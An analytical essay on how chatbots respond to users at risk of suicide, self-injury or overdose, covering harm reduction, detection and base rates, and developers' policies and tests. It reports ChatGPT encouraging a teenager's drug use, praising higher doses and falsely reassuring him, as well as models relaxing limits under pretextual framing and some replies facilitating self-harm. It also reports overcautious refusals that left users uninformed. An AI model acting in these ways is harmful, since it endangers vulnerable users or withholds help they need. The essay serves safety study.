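Some clinicians apply the same reasoning to patients who injure themselves to cope with distress and cannot yet stop. In 2011 NICE, the English health institute, told professionals that they could consider discussing less harmful ways of self-injuring with the patient and the wider care team if stopping was unrealistic in the short term. It also told them to make clear that there is no safe way to self-poison. NICE's 2022 guideline, which replaced that advice, focuses on coping strategies, wound care and information about complications as part of a wider plan for recovery.

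In *Should healthcare professionals sometimes allow harm?* (2017), Patrick Sullivan argues that professionals sometimes have a moral obligation to let patients injure themselves under an agreed treatment plan, because this causes less harm overall than trying to stop them. To prevent all self-injury on a psychiatric ward, staff may have to search patients, watch them constantly and restrain them. These measures can add to the distress that led to the self-injury and destroy patients' trust in staff. Patients may also start injuring themselves in secret, and more seriously.

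One objection is that harm reduction makes the clinician complicit in self-injury. Treating a wound without reproach, or deciding not to restrain someone, is easier to defend than supplying the means of injury. Syringe programmes also supply equipment, but a clean syringe helps prevent hepatitis, which the person injecting heroin never wanted. In self-injury, the person is seeking the injury itself, so a clinician who helps can make the harm less severe but cannot remove it.

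A practical worry with harm reduction is that the self-injury may escalate. The relief it brings may fade with repetition, so that the person needs a worse injury to get the same effect. Some psychologists think repeated injury also wears down the fear of death. Saltz and Leibowicz treat self-injury and suicide together in their primer, despite the difference in intent, because the two often occur in the same person over time. A plan that was reasonable at first may become dangerous within months, so someone has to keep checking what the patient intends.

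The philosopher Hanna Pickard and the psychiatrist Steve Pearce replied to Sullivan that the benefits of harm minimisation do not outweigh its harms outside community settings. Patients are often on a ward because their risk is high, and others may copy self-injury that they see staff permit. Sullivan's case depends on the claim that preventing self-injury on wards leads to more or worse injury in the long run, and neither side could point to a trial that had tested it. Harm minimisation seems most defensible for a patient living at home, whose injuries are not life-threatening and whose care team knows them well. A chatbot cannot examine a wound or notice a change in someone's manner, so it has little basis for advising anyone on safer ways to self-injure.

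Harm reduction does not extend to suicidal acts. A person injecting heroin and the nurse supervising them both want that person to survive. In a suicidal act, death is the intended outcome, so no safer version would achieve what the person intends. Measures that lower the chance of death, such as means restriction, work against that aim. The harm reduction practice of staying in contact does still apply, because many suicidal people also want help. A chatbot can keep talking with them while refusing to give information about methods.

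### Chatbots asked about drugs

On November 19, 2023, an 18-year-old Californian named Sam Nelson asked ChatGPT about the strength of a drug and said he didn't want to overdose by accident. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), based on chat logs from his mother, reports that the chatbot refused and suggested a health professional. Nelson replied that in that case he hoped he wouldn't overdose, and he closed the window.

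A harm reduction worker would have handled that exchange differently. Nelson wanted to survive and had said he could find little information elsewhere, so the refusal left him no better informed and just as likely to take the drug. A useful answer could have told him which kinds of drugs are dangerous together, how to recognise an overdose, why he shouldn't take anything alone and when to call an ambulance. None of this requires recommending a dose or gives the reader a new reason to take the drug.

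Over the next 18 months ChatGPT went to the opposite extreme. It gave Nelson doses, helped him plan further drug use and suggested music to go with it. When he proposed taking more of a drug next time, it praised his "good harm reduction instincts". This badly misused the term, because harm reduction aims to make drug use safer and ChatGPT was helping him take a higher dose.

In May 2025 a friend used Nelson's account to ask for help with a possible overdose, and ChatGPT correctly called it a life-threatening emergency. Over the following ten hours its warnings weakened, and at one point it described a worrying symptom as normal. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that nobody could answer that question properly without discussing the dangers, and that Nelson was right to be worried.

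Nelson survived that episode. He later told his mother about his alcohol and drug use, and on May 30 they went to a clinic to arrange treatment. He died of an overdose the next day, aged 19, hours after discussing with ChatGPT what he had taken. In that last conversation, it warned him of danger but also gave him conditional advice about taking another drug, and the toxicology report showed that he had not met the condition. Smolin criticizes chatbots for not asking the follow-up questions that safe medical advice depends on.

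OpenAI told SFGATE that the death was heartbreaking and that its models are designed to give factual information, refuse or safely handle harmful requests, and encourage people to seek support. Nelson's parents sued the company on May 12, 2026. According to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*, OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on an outdated version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It also said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care and that the company has kept improving the chatbot's responses in acute situations. In September, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* (2026), Nelson's mother asked the US Congress who is responsible when a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice.

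We cannot tell from the chat logs whether Nelson would have lived without ChatGPT. He was using drugs heavily to cope with anxiety and depression, and might have found bad advice elsewhere. But the logs contain both encouragement and false reassurance, the two ways a chatbot can increase harm instead of reducing it. In the inequality, encouragement raises e if the person takes drugs more often, and q if they take larger amounts. False reassurance raises e if the person goes ahead with something they would otherwise have avoided, and q if they wait too long to call for help.

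Personalisation makes both more likely. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT with questions from people posing as teenagers, and nearly half the time the chatbot gave further information unprompted, including a playlist for a party with drugs. The center's head, Imran Ahmed, told PBS that the danger was "a bespoke plan for the individual" from something that users see as a trusted companion. Nelson's earlier conversations had filled the space ChatGPT keeps for a user's history and were shaping its answers. That history could also have shown that his drug use was getting worse.

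Staff at a supervised consumption site give personal advice, but they can also watch the person's breathing and step in if the advice turns out to be wrong. A chatbot that recommends a dose gives similar advice without being able to monitor the person or step in.

SFGATE reports that the model Nelson used scored 32% on realistic cases and 0% on hard ones in OpenAI's own test of health conversations, and that a newer model still scored below 70% on realistic cases in August 2025. The scores measure how well answers met a list of criteria, so 32% does not mean that two thirds of the answers were false. The test covered health in general, and a model might do better or worse on drugs.

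Newer models have more medical knowledge, but even perfect knowledge of pharmacology would not show what is in a pill from a dealer or what else the user has taken and not mentioned. A general warning remains true without those facts, but any one of them could make a personal dose wrong.

### Choosing between restriction and harm reduction

Whether to share or restrict information about a drug's dangers depends first on whether the person wants to survive. Someone who does has a reason to use a warning to avoid harm, but someone who doesn't may use it as instructions, so restriction is the right approach for them.

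Harm reduction also depends on how likely a single episode is to kill, because it works through repeated contact over months and the person has to survive each episode. When death is very likely, even halving the risk leaves it far too high. A chatbot that learns someone is about to take such a lethal combination of substances should tell them plainly not to, and explain how to get emergency help if they already have.

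Finally, a refusal may send the person to a worse source. Some Ontario clinics prescribed opioids to people who would otherwise buy them on the street. *‘I won’t make it without this program’* (2025), a study of what happened when those programmes closed, reports that the street supply now contains fentanyl, nitazenes and veterinary sedatives. Refusal does serious harm in that situation, but much less when the alternative is no more dangerous or is hard to find.

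These tests favour harm reduction for opioid dependence, because most people who inject want to live, survive most injections, and will buy from a dealer if a clinic turns them away. In a suicidal crisis, the first test, whether the person wants to live, is enough to favour restriction. Self-injury falls between these cases, and the better approach can change with the person's intent.

Someone who asks a chatbot about the dangers of a drug may be planning to take it at a party or to attempt suicide, and may not say which. Warning signs of an overdose, advice not to be alone and a way to reach help are useful in either case. An exact dose could help a suicidal person die, and it may be wrong for someone taking the drug at a party.

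## Recognising danger in a conversation when the user hides it

Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug can hide a wish to die by not mentioning it, by giving another reason for asking, or by mentioning their despair in one conversation and asking about the drug in another.

Some people tell a chatbot what they hide from everyone else. The parents of the 29-year-old woman who confided only in ChatGPT had noticed that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but according to NPR they assumed she was worried about finding a job. People who also hide their intentions from the chatbot are much harder to study, because they leave no record of what they hid.

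### What clinicians can and cannot predict

Clinicians judge suicide risk by combining several kinds of evidence. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish explicit statements, such as "I want to die", from indirect ones about feeling like a burden or cut off from other people. Changes in language, such as more personal pronouns and emotional words, can also be a sign. Clinicians also consider recent legal trouble, isolation, past trauma and access to lethal means. Many people who are not suicidal show several of these signs.

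Past attempts and past self-injury are the strongest predictors, but they still predict poorly for any one person. Carroll and colleagues estimated that 1.6% of patients seen in hospital for self-harm die by suicide within a year, so predicting death in that period for every such patient would be wrong more than 98% of the time. Relying on past attempts also misses people who have none, such as those in the Minnesota study who died in their first recorded attempt.

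Some specialists therefore doubt that clinicians should assign risk levels at all. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that a person labelled low risk may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned, while someone labelled high risk may no longer be in distress and may be harmed by psychiatric care they do not need.

A chatbot has to notice that someone may be in danger now, which is easier than forecasting deaths, and it can ask. Crisis hotlines use a method called QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), in which people with brief training ask directly whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves and has a plan. A direct question helps when the user is ambivalent or has been waiting for someone to ask, but it helps less when the user is determined to hide the answer.

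### One message at a time

The simplest detector is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, applied to each message as it arrives. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs alongside Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. A fast first stage flags anything that might concern suicide or self-injury, and a slower language model then checks each flag. If the model confirms the risk, the user sees a banner with crisis resources, and the system monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. The classifier's input does not include Ash's replies, so the chatbot's mistakes do not affect its results.

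To measure how often this system fails, the researchers examined 20,000 real conversations from users who had consented. They used a separate language model to flag signs of risk, and clinical psychologists reviewed conversations that it flagged but the classifier did not. The psychologists found three mentions of self-injury that had not triggered crisis resources, and no such failures involving suicide. The three misses were 0.38% of the conversations the language model flagged.

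That is encouraging for people who say something recognisable. It is much weaker evidence about people who hide the danger, because psychologists didn't read any conversation that both programs missed. Stamatis and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on failures. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash. People who use a mental health app and agree to share their conversations are also probably more open than most.

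Checking single messages intrudes least on privacy, since the company's computers already have to process the text to reply. But a stored label marking someone as possibly suicidal is sensitive health information, even if it is wrong.

### Why a stated purpose cannot settle the matter

Many people ask about suicide for a novel, a course or their work, and most of those who give such a reason are telling the truth. Others have used false reasons to get past safeguards. How much a stated purpose should reassure a chatbot depends on who gives it:

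odds of risk after hearing the purpose = odds before × (share of at-risk users who give it ÷ share of other users who give it)

Suppose that 2 in 100 people who ask a certain question are at risk. If half of the at-risk users and half of the others say the question is for a novel, the risk among those who give that reason is still 2 in 100. If only a quarter of the at-risk users give it, while half of the others still do, the risk falls to about 1 in 100. Once people learn that a particular reason gets a fuller answer, those with something to hide are more likely to give it, and it becomes less informative.

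In this example, a chatbot that assumed everyone who gave the reason was lying would be wrong about 98 times in 100. It would turn away writers and students, and possibly people trying to understand a relative's death. A chatbot can instead consider whether the stated purpose requires the details requested, and whether anything else in the conversation fits poorly with that purpose.

Current models do not always make that second comparison well. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published tests of 77 model versions from eight developers. It used 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult cases, to produce more than 50,000 conversations. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they would still help with creative writing even when details suggested that it might be about the user's own death. Transluce rightly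 calls this a grey area, because writing about despair can also help a person cope with it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a related weakness in Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released that September. Reviewers found the model somewhat more easily swayed than its predecessor by context that made a harmful request seem legitimate. Their example was about extremism, so it is only indirect evidence about suicide.

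### The whole conversation

A question about medicines can look ordinary unless the model also considers what the user wrote an hour earlier. A model that reads the whole conversation can make that connection, but models become less reliable as conversations grow longer. In 2025 OpenAI gave the example of ChatGPT correctly suggesting a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then many messages later giving an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Some of OpenAI's classifiers had also underestimated how serious a conversation was.

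Some conversations are very long. Sharma and colleagues found people who had 50 to more than 100 exchanges with Claude in one conversation to get ready-made romantic messages.

By October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations, even on examples chosen because models were likely to fail them. Anthropic's 2026 results on suicide and self-harm show that the problem remains. The table gives the scores for Fable 5.1, first through the interface for outside developers and then in the Claude.ai app, where Anthropic adds its own standing instructions.

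| Test | Developer interface, no added instructions | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless reply to a single risky message | 99.3% | 100% |
| Appropriate replies throughout a conversation | 60% (±14 points) | 94% (±7 points) |

The drop to 60% is too large to be explained only by a conversation having more chances to fail than a single message. If each reply had a separate 0.7% chance of going wrong, 87% of conversations with 20 replies would go well, and the figure would fall to 60% only after more than 70 replies. The longer tests must also be harder in some other way. Policy experts wrote the goals and tactics for the simulated users in these tests, and the tests may also apply a stricter standard.

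These scores are based on replies, so they measure recognition only indirectly. Anthropic's reviewers saw the model sometimes help before establishing what the user intended, which is a failure of recognition. They also saw it relax a limit it had already set, which can happen even when the model has recognised the danger. However, it asked users directly about suicidal thoughts more often than its predecessor, and was better at distinguishing those thoughts from an urge to self-injure.

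The difference between the two columns suggests that standing instructions help a lot. But Transluce found that models were not generally safer in consumer apps than through the developer interface, apart from the apps' banners with crisis resources. Both results could be right, because Transluce looked at several companies and 14 kinds of behaviour. Anthropic also updated its instructions before launch to fix weaknesses its testers had found, so its tests may overstate how much the instructions help.

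OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers the case closest to concealment. Its tests include conversations about self-harm in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends, but the conversation as a whole can. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these tests. Because OpenAI designed them to be difficult, they are useful for comparing models but give little indication of how often ChatGPT misses a real user in danger.

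Reading a whole conversation need not involve collecting more text, since the model already uses earlier messages to reply. The additional loss of privacy comes from what the system infers. A person who never mentioned suicide may not expect a company to infer a risk of it from remarks about sleep, money and giving away a pet.

### Earlier conversations

Opening a new chat clears the context, whether or not the user means to hide anything. In 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to carry a warning from one conversation into the next. In May 2026 it introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety work. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. GPT-6 Astra's tests include a similar safeguard that combines signals from several conversations.

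OpenAI scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a note can make the chatbot cautious in later conversations, even when nothing the user says there explains the caution. In everyday chats, OpenAI's testers had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

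The 39% improvement in safe responses for suicide and self-harm across separate conversations is hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no starting rate. If it is a relative gain, the rate could have risen from 70% to 97%, which would leave few failures in the test, or from 40% to 56%, which would leave many.

Memory of this kind intrudes on privacy more than reading the current conversation does, because a remark someone made on a bad night can affect how the chatbot treats them later. Some people may also tell a chatbot less if they know it keeps notes, just as some already hold back from clinicians, and that would make the memory less useful. Keeping notes for only a short time helps, but the system then has no record of earlier crises for someone whose crises come months apart. Notes tied to an account are also unavailable when a person switches to another company's chatbot.

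Privacy restrictions are also part of the reason Sharma and colleagues analysed only single conversations. Their tool summarised patterns without showing them what individual users wrote. Their estimate of how many conversations show severe vulnerability therefore misses vulnerability that a user revealed only in another chat. They also mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Some users returned to say they regretted sending messages Claude had written for them, but a user who was seriously harmed might never return.

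### Estimated age

A company can also use information about the account, most importantly the user's age. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra applies stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. Anthropic instead requires Claude users to be adults, so a teenager who gets access anyway is using a product meant for adults.

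Age is a weak indicator of whether a particular person is in danger. Young people are one of the groups with a higher risk of suicide, but most teenagers who use a chatbot are not suicidal. An age estimate is more useful for deciding how cautious to be once other signs appear.

Age estimates go wrong in both directions. If 100,000 of a million users are under 18, a system that correctly identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors would miss 10,000 minors and restrict 45,000 adults. A third of the people it treated as minors would be adults. These rates are invented to illustrate that even a fairly accurate system makes many mistakes at this scale.

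An adult whom an age-estimation system mistakes for a teenager loses access to some content and may have to show an identity document to get it back. A teenager mistaken for an adult loses protections without knowing it, and might be glad to lose them. Developers who worry most about mistaking teenagers for adults will restrict more adults, including some who want to discuss their own distress frankly. Estimating age also means analysing every user's behaviour, including that of the great majority who will never be in danger.

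Identifying a user's age correctly is only the first step. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that protections for teenagers did not work as parents would expect. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the version for teenagers extensively and found that it failed in five key areas.

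### Why most warnings can be false

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when few users are in danger. Its sensitivity is the share of at-risk users it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe users it does not flag. If 0.15% of a million users are at risk, a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of those 1,500 people. With 99% specificity, it also flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people. Only about 12% of the 11,335 people it flags are at risk.

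Concealment makes this worse. The table shows what happens if it halves the number of true cases that the detector catches.

| Specificity | Concealment | At-risk users flagged | Safe users flagged | Share of flagged users at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | No added effect | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99% | Halves the cases caught | 675 | 9,985 | 6% |
| 99.9% | No added effect | 1,350 | about 999 | 57% |
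| 99.9% | Halves the cases caught | 675 | about 999 | 40% |

The sensitivity and specificity are illustrative and do not describe any company's detector. The 0.15% is OpenAI's 2025 estimate, which leaves out people who hide their intent.

That omission can hide a serious failure. Suppose another 1,500 of the million users are at risk but conceal it completely, and the detector catches none of them. It still flags 1,350 people at risk and nearly 10,000 who are safe, so about 12% of its warnings are correct, as before. A company that checks only whether its warnings are correct would not notice that the detector now misses 1,650 of the 3,000 people at risk, instead of 150 of 1,500.

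It also matters whether a detector assesses single messages or whole conversations. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector with the same 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity were applied to messages, only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. If its errors were independent, a safe user who sent 100 messages would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Stamatis and colleagues' figures imply that about 4% of the Ash conversations contained possible signs of suicide or self-injury. If 4% of conversations involved real risk, about 79% of the detector's warnings would be correct. A detector that works well in a mental health app can therefore work badly in a general chatbot.

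Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a warning, but then they miss more at-risk users. A second check, like the one in Ash, can help. If it kept 95% of the true warnings in the first row of the table and removed 95% of the false ones, about 1,280 at-risk users and 500 safe users would still be flagged, and 72% of the warnings would be correct. But it could not recover anyone the first check had missed, and in practice both checks may make the same mistakes.

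With 800 million weekly users, ChatGPT's size in late 2025, the detector in the first row would flag about nine million people a week, too many for human reviewers to check. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing material, one of whom felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Each false alarm that reaches such a team also exposes the private conversation of someone who was in no danger.

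How accurate a warning needs to be depends on the response it triggers. At 12% accuracy, asking users whether they are safe is easily worth it, because the question does little harm if the warning is wrong and may reach someone in time if it is right. Sending the police to nearly 10,000 people who were in no danger would be indefensible.

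## What a chatbot says and withholds once it sees danger

When a chatbot has reason to think a user is in danger, most of what it can do to help is in its next few replies. Developers usually start by having it refuse to explain methods of self-harm and give a helpline number. Clinicians who work with suicidal people also do several other things, each of which protects the person in a different way.

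### The parts of a reply

A safe reply leaves out anything that would make a suicide attempt easier or more deadly. Clinicians do something similar when they write a safety plan with a patient and agree on how to put dangerous items in the home out of reach. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe part of a request and answer the rest where it safely can. Someone who mentions suicidal thoughts while asking about an antidepressant could still learn which side effects require seeing a doctor.

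Acknowledging distress matters because a person who feels dismissed is unlikely to say more. Therapists call a trusting, collaborative relationship with a patient the therapeutic alliance, and Saltz and Leibowicz describe it as the foundation for every other treatment. The alliance leaves room for disagreement. A skilled clinician accepts that a patient feels like a burden, then suggests that they examine the evidence for that belief together. A chatbot that only agrees may strengthen the belief. Cheerful reassurance is the opposite mistake, and OpenAI (2025) ruled it out in the October version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

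A chatbot can find out what kind of help a person needs by asking directly about immediate danger. Someone who wishes they were dead but has no plan may need a long talk and an appointment, while someone with a plan and the means to carry it out needs another person with them now. The sample replies in the 2025 Model Spec express concern and offer helplines but don't include a question about a plan, so both people would get much the same answer.

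A crisis referral connects the user with a trained person who can assess the danger and, if it is imminent, send emergency services. Saltz and Leibowicz note that fear of involuntary hospitalisation keeps some people from calling, just as it keeps some from disclosing suicidal thoughts.

Coping techniques can help someone get through the next few minutes. In a grounding exercise, for example, the person names things they can see, touch and hear, which draws attention away from an overwhelming emotion. A safety plan, which is meant to last longer, lists the person's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact, emergency numbers and steps to keep dangerous things out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that "call 988" is not a safety plan. A chatbot could help someone write one, but it could not check whether anyone followed it.

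All of this takes time, which is the main reason to stay in the conversation. Someone who will not answer a direct question at first may answer it ten minutes later.

### The case against ending with a phone number

The simplest policy is to refuse, show a helpline number and end the chat. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that this technically provides a resource but is not necessarily adequate support. They quote McBain and colleagues, who call such endings "hard stops" and suggest they can be a missed opportunity.

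By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Some of them have already decided not to call a helpline, so giving them the number again achieves little. A chatbot that continues the conversation can ask what is stopping them, suggest texting instead, or help them write a message to a friend.

There is also a serious argument for ending the conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots behaved more worryingly as simulated conversations went on. A developer that keeps a distressed person talking for hours may be exposing them to its product's worst replies. Companies that measure success by time spent in the app also have a commercial reason to keep the conversation going.

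The chatbot can address both concerns without abandoning the user by keeping the helpline visible, holding to its earlier refusals and steering the conversation towards other people who could help. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that intervening when a conversation first began to go wrong reduced the concerning behaviour. If a product becomes so unreliable that ending the conversation is safer than continuing it, its developer should not be offering it to people in crisis.

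### Does withholding information work like means restriction?

A refusal restricts access to knowledge, which is much harder to restrict than access to a pesticide or the edge of a bridge. Anyone who keeps looking can probably find another source. The earlier formula for deaths averted, B(f − s·g), still applies, where B is the number of refused requests, f is the risk of death after a full answer from the chatbot, s is the share of people who look elsewhere after a refusal, and g is the risk of death after they do.

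Suppose that a chatbot refuses 1,000 people, that 2% of them would have died if it had answered (f), and that they all go to another source, where the death rate is g. The refusal averts deaths only if g is lower than f. If g is 1.5%, it averts five deaths. If a fifth of the people give up looking instead, and the rest face the same 1.5%, it averts eight. If everyone moves to a worse chatbot, where g is 3%, the refusal adds ten deaths. These percentages are invented to show what the result depends on.

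Delay reduces s, because some people will stop looking or their crisis will ease. The delay may be only a minute, shorter even than the ten-minute crises that many Austrian patients reported. But a person who turns to a search engine in that minute will probably see another offer of help. Saltz and Leibowicz note that search engines have shown crisis resources for more than a decade.

Denying tailored help makes g lower than f. A web page gives everyone the same text, while a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and apply general information to one person's circumstances. It can also remove a doubt that might have stopped the person, and a friendly, fluent answer may feel like permission.

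The closest large body of evidence concerns news coverage. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, a 2020 meta-analysis in the BMJ by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, found that suicides rose by 13% after the media reported a celebrity's death by suicide, and that deaths by the same method rose by 30% when reports named the method. This suggests that information about methods affects what people do. But news reaches millions of people who were not looking for that information, whereas a chatbot answers someone who asked for it and may already know a good deal.

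There is no evidence comparing what happens to similar people after a refusal and after an answer, so nobody can reliably estimate how many lives refusals save. The case for refusing is instead that users lose little by it. Unlike warnings about drug interactions, detailed instructions for suicide have almost no protective use, so even a small chance of preventing a death justifies withholding them.

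### When the user gives a new reason

A user may say they want to die, ask about a method, and then give a harmless reason for asking after the chatbot refuses. That reason is less reassuring than it would be from someone else, because the user's disclosure already raised the odds that they are in danger. If the disclosure raised the risk to 40 in 100, a reason that at-risk users give half as often as others lowers it only to 25 in 100.

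A developer could withhold the normal answer permanently, restore it after a delay, or restore it after a fresh assessment of the user's safety. The table compares these three rules for 1,000 such users, using invented figures. Of these users, 250 are still in danger, and 200 of those 250 will be out of danger a day later. The assessment correctly identifies 60% of the users in danger and leads the chatbot to wrongly refuse 10% of the rest.

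| Rule | People in danger who get the answer | Other people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Never restore | 0 | 750 |
| Restore after a day | 50 | 0, but everyone waits a day |
| Restore after a fresh assessment | 100 | 75 |

How much those 750 refusals matter depends on what the chatbot refuses. If it withholds only the working details of a method, a novelist loses very little, because a scene can convey despair and its aftermath without those details. If it refuses every request that touches on death, it also fails bereaved people, students and anyone writing about a painful time in their lives.

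A delay suits short crises but fails when the danger lasts or returns. The risk of suicide stays elevated for months after an attempt, so a waiting period of a day or even a month would end while many people were still in danger.

A fresh assessment depends on honest answers, and people who want the information have a reason to lie. OpenAI's 2025 rules on illegal activity address a similar problem. Under these rules, a model should refuse someone who has revealed an illegal purpose, even if it would give another person the same information. It should also never ask users what they intend in order to decide whether to comply.

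The second rule doesn't fully fit suicide, because asking about intent is part of helping. A chatbot can resolve the conflict by asking for the sake of the person's safety. The answer should change how it supports the user, and may allow a return to ordinary conversation, including general questions about medicines or help with a story about grief. But the chatbot should not give method details, even if the user says "I'm fine now."

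A user's new reason for asking is weaker evidence that the risk has fallen than several signs together, such as time without further warning signs, a believable account of what has changed, and contact with a clinician or someone the user trusts. A chatbot usually can't verify any of these, so they justify relaxing its caution gradually, starting with the topics where a mistake would do least harm.

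OpenAI's safety summaries resemble a delay in that they expire. Mental health experts helped the company decide when to create a summary and how long the model should consider earlier events, but its May 2026 announcement does not specify that period. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under the October 2026 rules, models should use a person's history without generalising too far from it. If a user disclosed suicidal thoughts in March, the model should not treat a request for a recipe in April as a warning sign.

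### What the companies' rules allow

The Model Spec gives its instructions different levels of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root-level rule, but users and businesses that build on the models can change many of the defaults below it. In the October 2025 version, the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm was a root-level rule. The ban also covered indirect signs of danger. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an everyday item, and the model responds to the possible danger instead of answering.

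OpenAI's guidance on how to talk about mental health, including the instruction to "never change or quit the conversation", was a user-level default that users could override. They could ask ChatGPT to drop the sympathetic tone or change the subject, but could not authorize it to help with self-harm. The advice to seek immediate help in imminent danger would also remain, because it was part of a root-level rule that users could not override.

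OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists harm minimization and human agency among the spec's five underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new section on how a model should use conversations and memories to judge what people intend. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same, so the spec probably still separates fixed protections from adjustable ones.

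The new text also warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks being paternalistic. It suggests that models point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect. This works well for someone about to send an angry email, but a person in a suicidal crisis may be unable to reflect for several hours, so the ban on enabling self-harm can't depend on the user's agreement.

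Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining reasons than on ranking rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution lets business customers limit what Claude will discuss, but they cannot stop it from pointing users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal problems, but only while there are no signs of risk. If signs appear, Claude can suggest it again.

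According to Saltz and Leibowicz's survey of policies in February 2026, when the filter on Google's Gemini classifies a prompt as very probably about suicide or self-harm, the model directs the user to crisis resources and doesn't continue the conversation. This rule is hard to object to, and users can't talk the system out of it, but they also can't explain that the filter has made a mistake.

Meta leaves more to the developers who use its Llama models. It provides a separate safety model, Llama Guard, that can identify and block replies encouraging self-harm, but each developer decides whether to turn it on. Meta's terms prohibit using Llama for self-harm, but they don't block harmful replies in an app that has no filter. Saltz and Leibowicz found that xAI also prohibits self-harm content, though its users reportedly receive crisis resources inconsistently. They found no mention of self-harm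 in the terms of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

When an adult asks for fiction, a chatbot may cover more subjects but give little more practical detail. The 2025 Model Spec permits some graphic material in artistic work but makes no exception for stories in its ban on detailed, harmful instructions. A chatbot can therefore help an adult novelist write about a character's suicide and the family's grief without giving an accurate account of the method.

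OpenAI has its models take extra care with under-18s over self-harm, graphic content and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Its rules for under-18s also apply when a request is framed as fiction or education. This makes the rules harder to get around, but it may also frustrate a 16-year-old who is writing about a friend's death.

The rules do not guarantee that a chatbot will follow them. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes Common Sense Media's tests, which used more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen version in August 2026. The protection against explicit sexual roleplay worked, but others failed, and some got worse after the launch.

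*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a wider benchmark that also made no allowance for fiction, tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children and found failure rates of 2% to 58%. Only four of its twelve categories concern a child's own use of a chatbot. The rest cover people using one to exploit children, so the overall rates are weak evidence of how the models reply to suicidal teenagers.

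### How well chatbots reply

Logs of real conversations avoid the main weakness of tests, which rely on invented users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers confirmed that users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

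At least a third of the disclosures therefore received neither. Some of those replies may still have been kind, because the chatbots often acknowledged the user's feelings. But a kind reply to a suicidal disclosure is incomplete if it includes no attempt to protect the person.

These conversations show what can happen when safeguards fail, but the sample is too small and unusual to give a general failure rate. The 9.9% represents about seven messages, so the rate in similar conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 19%. The true uncertainty is larger, because one person may have made several of the disclosures. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists had already written about some of the others.

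A language model did most of the labelling. On a sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another. The agreement scores were 0.57 and 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For labels about harm, the researchers set a stricter threshold to avoid false positives, so they may have missed some dangerous replies.

Weilnhammer and colleagues controlled the test by simulating the users. They combined five psychological vulnerabilities, including depression, psychosis and mania, with six things a user might want, such as approval for a risky plan. They tested each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations. One language model played the user and tried to draw out unsafe behaviour, while another rated the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). A conversation ended when the simulated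 user judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten exchanges.

The chatbots did worst with psychosis and mania. They often failed by validating a user's feelings or sharing their excitement. This would help other people, but for someone in a manic episode it can feed the beliefs that put them in danger. Many of these users would not mention suicide, so a helpline message triggered by suicidal language would not reach them.

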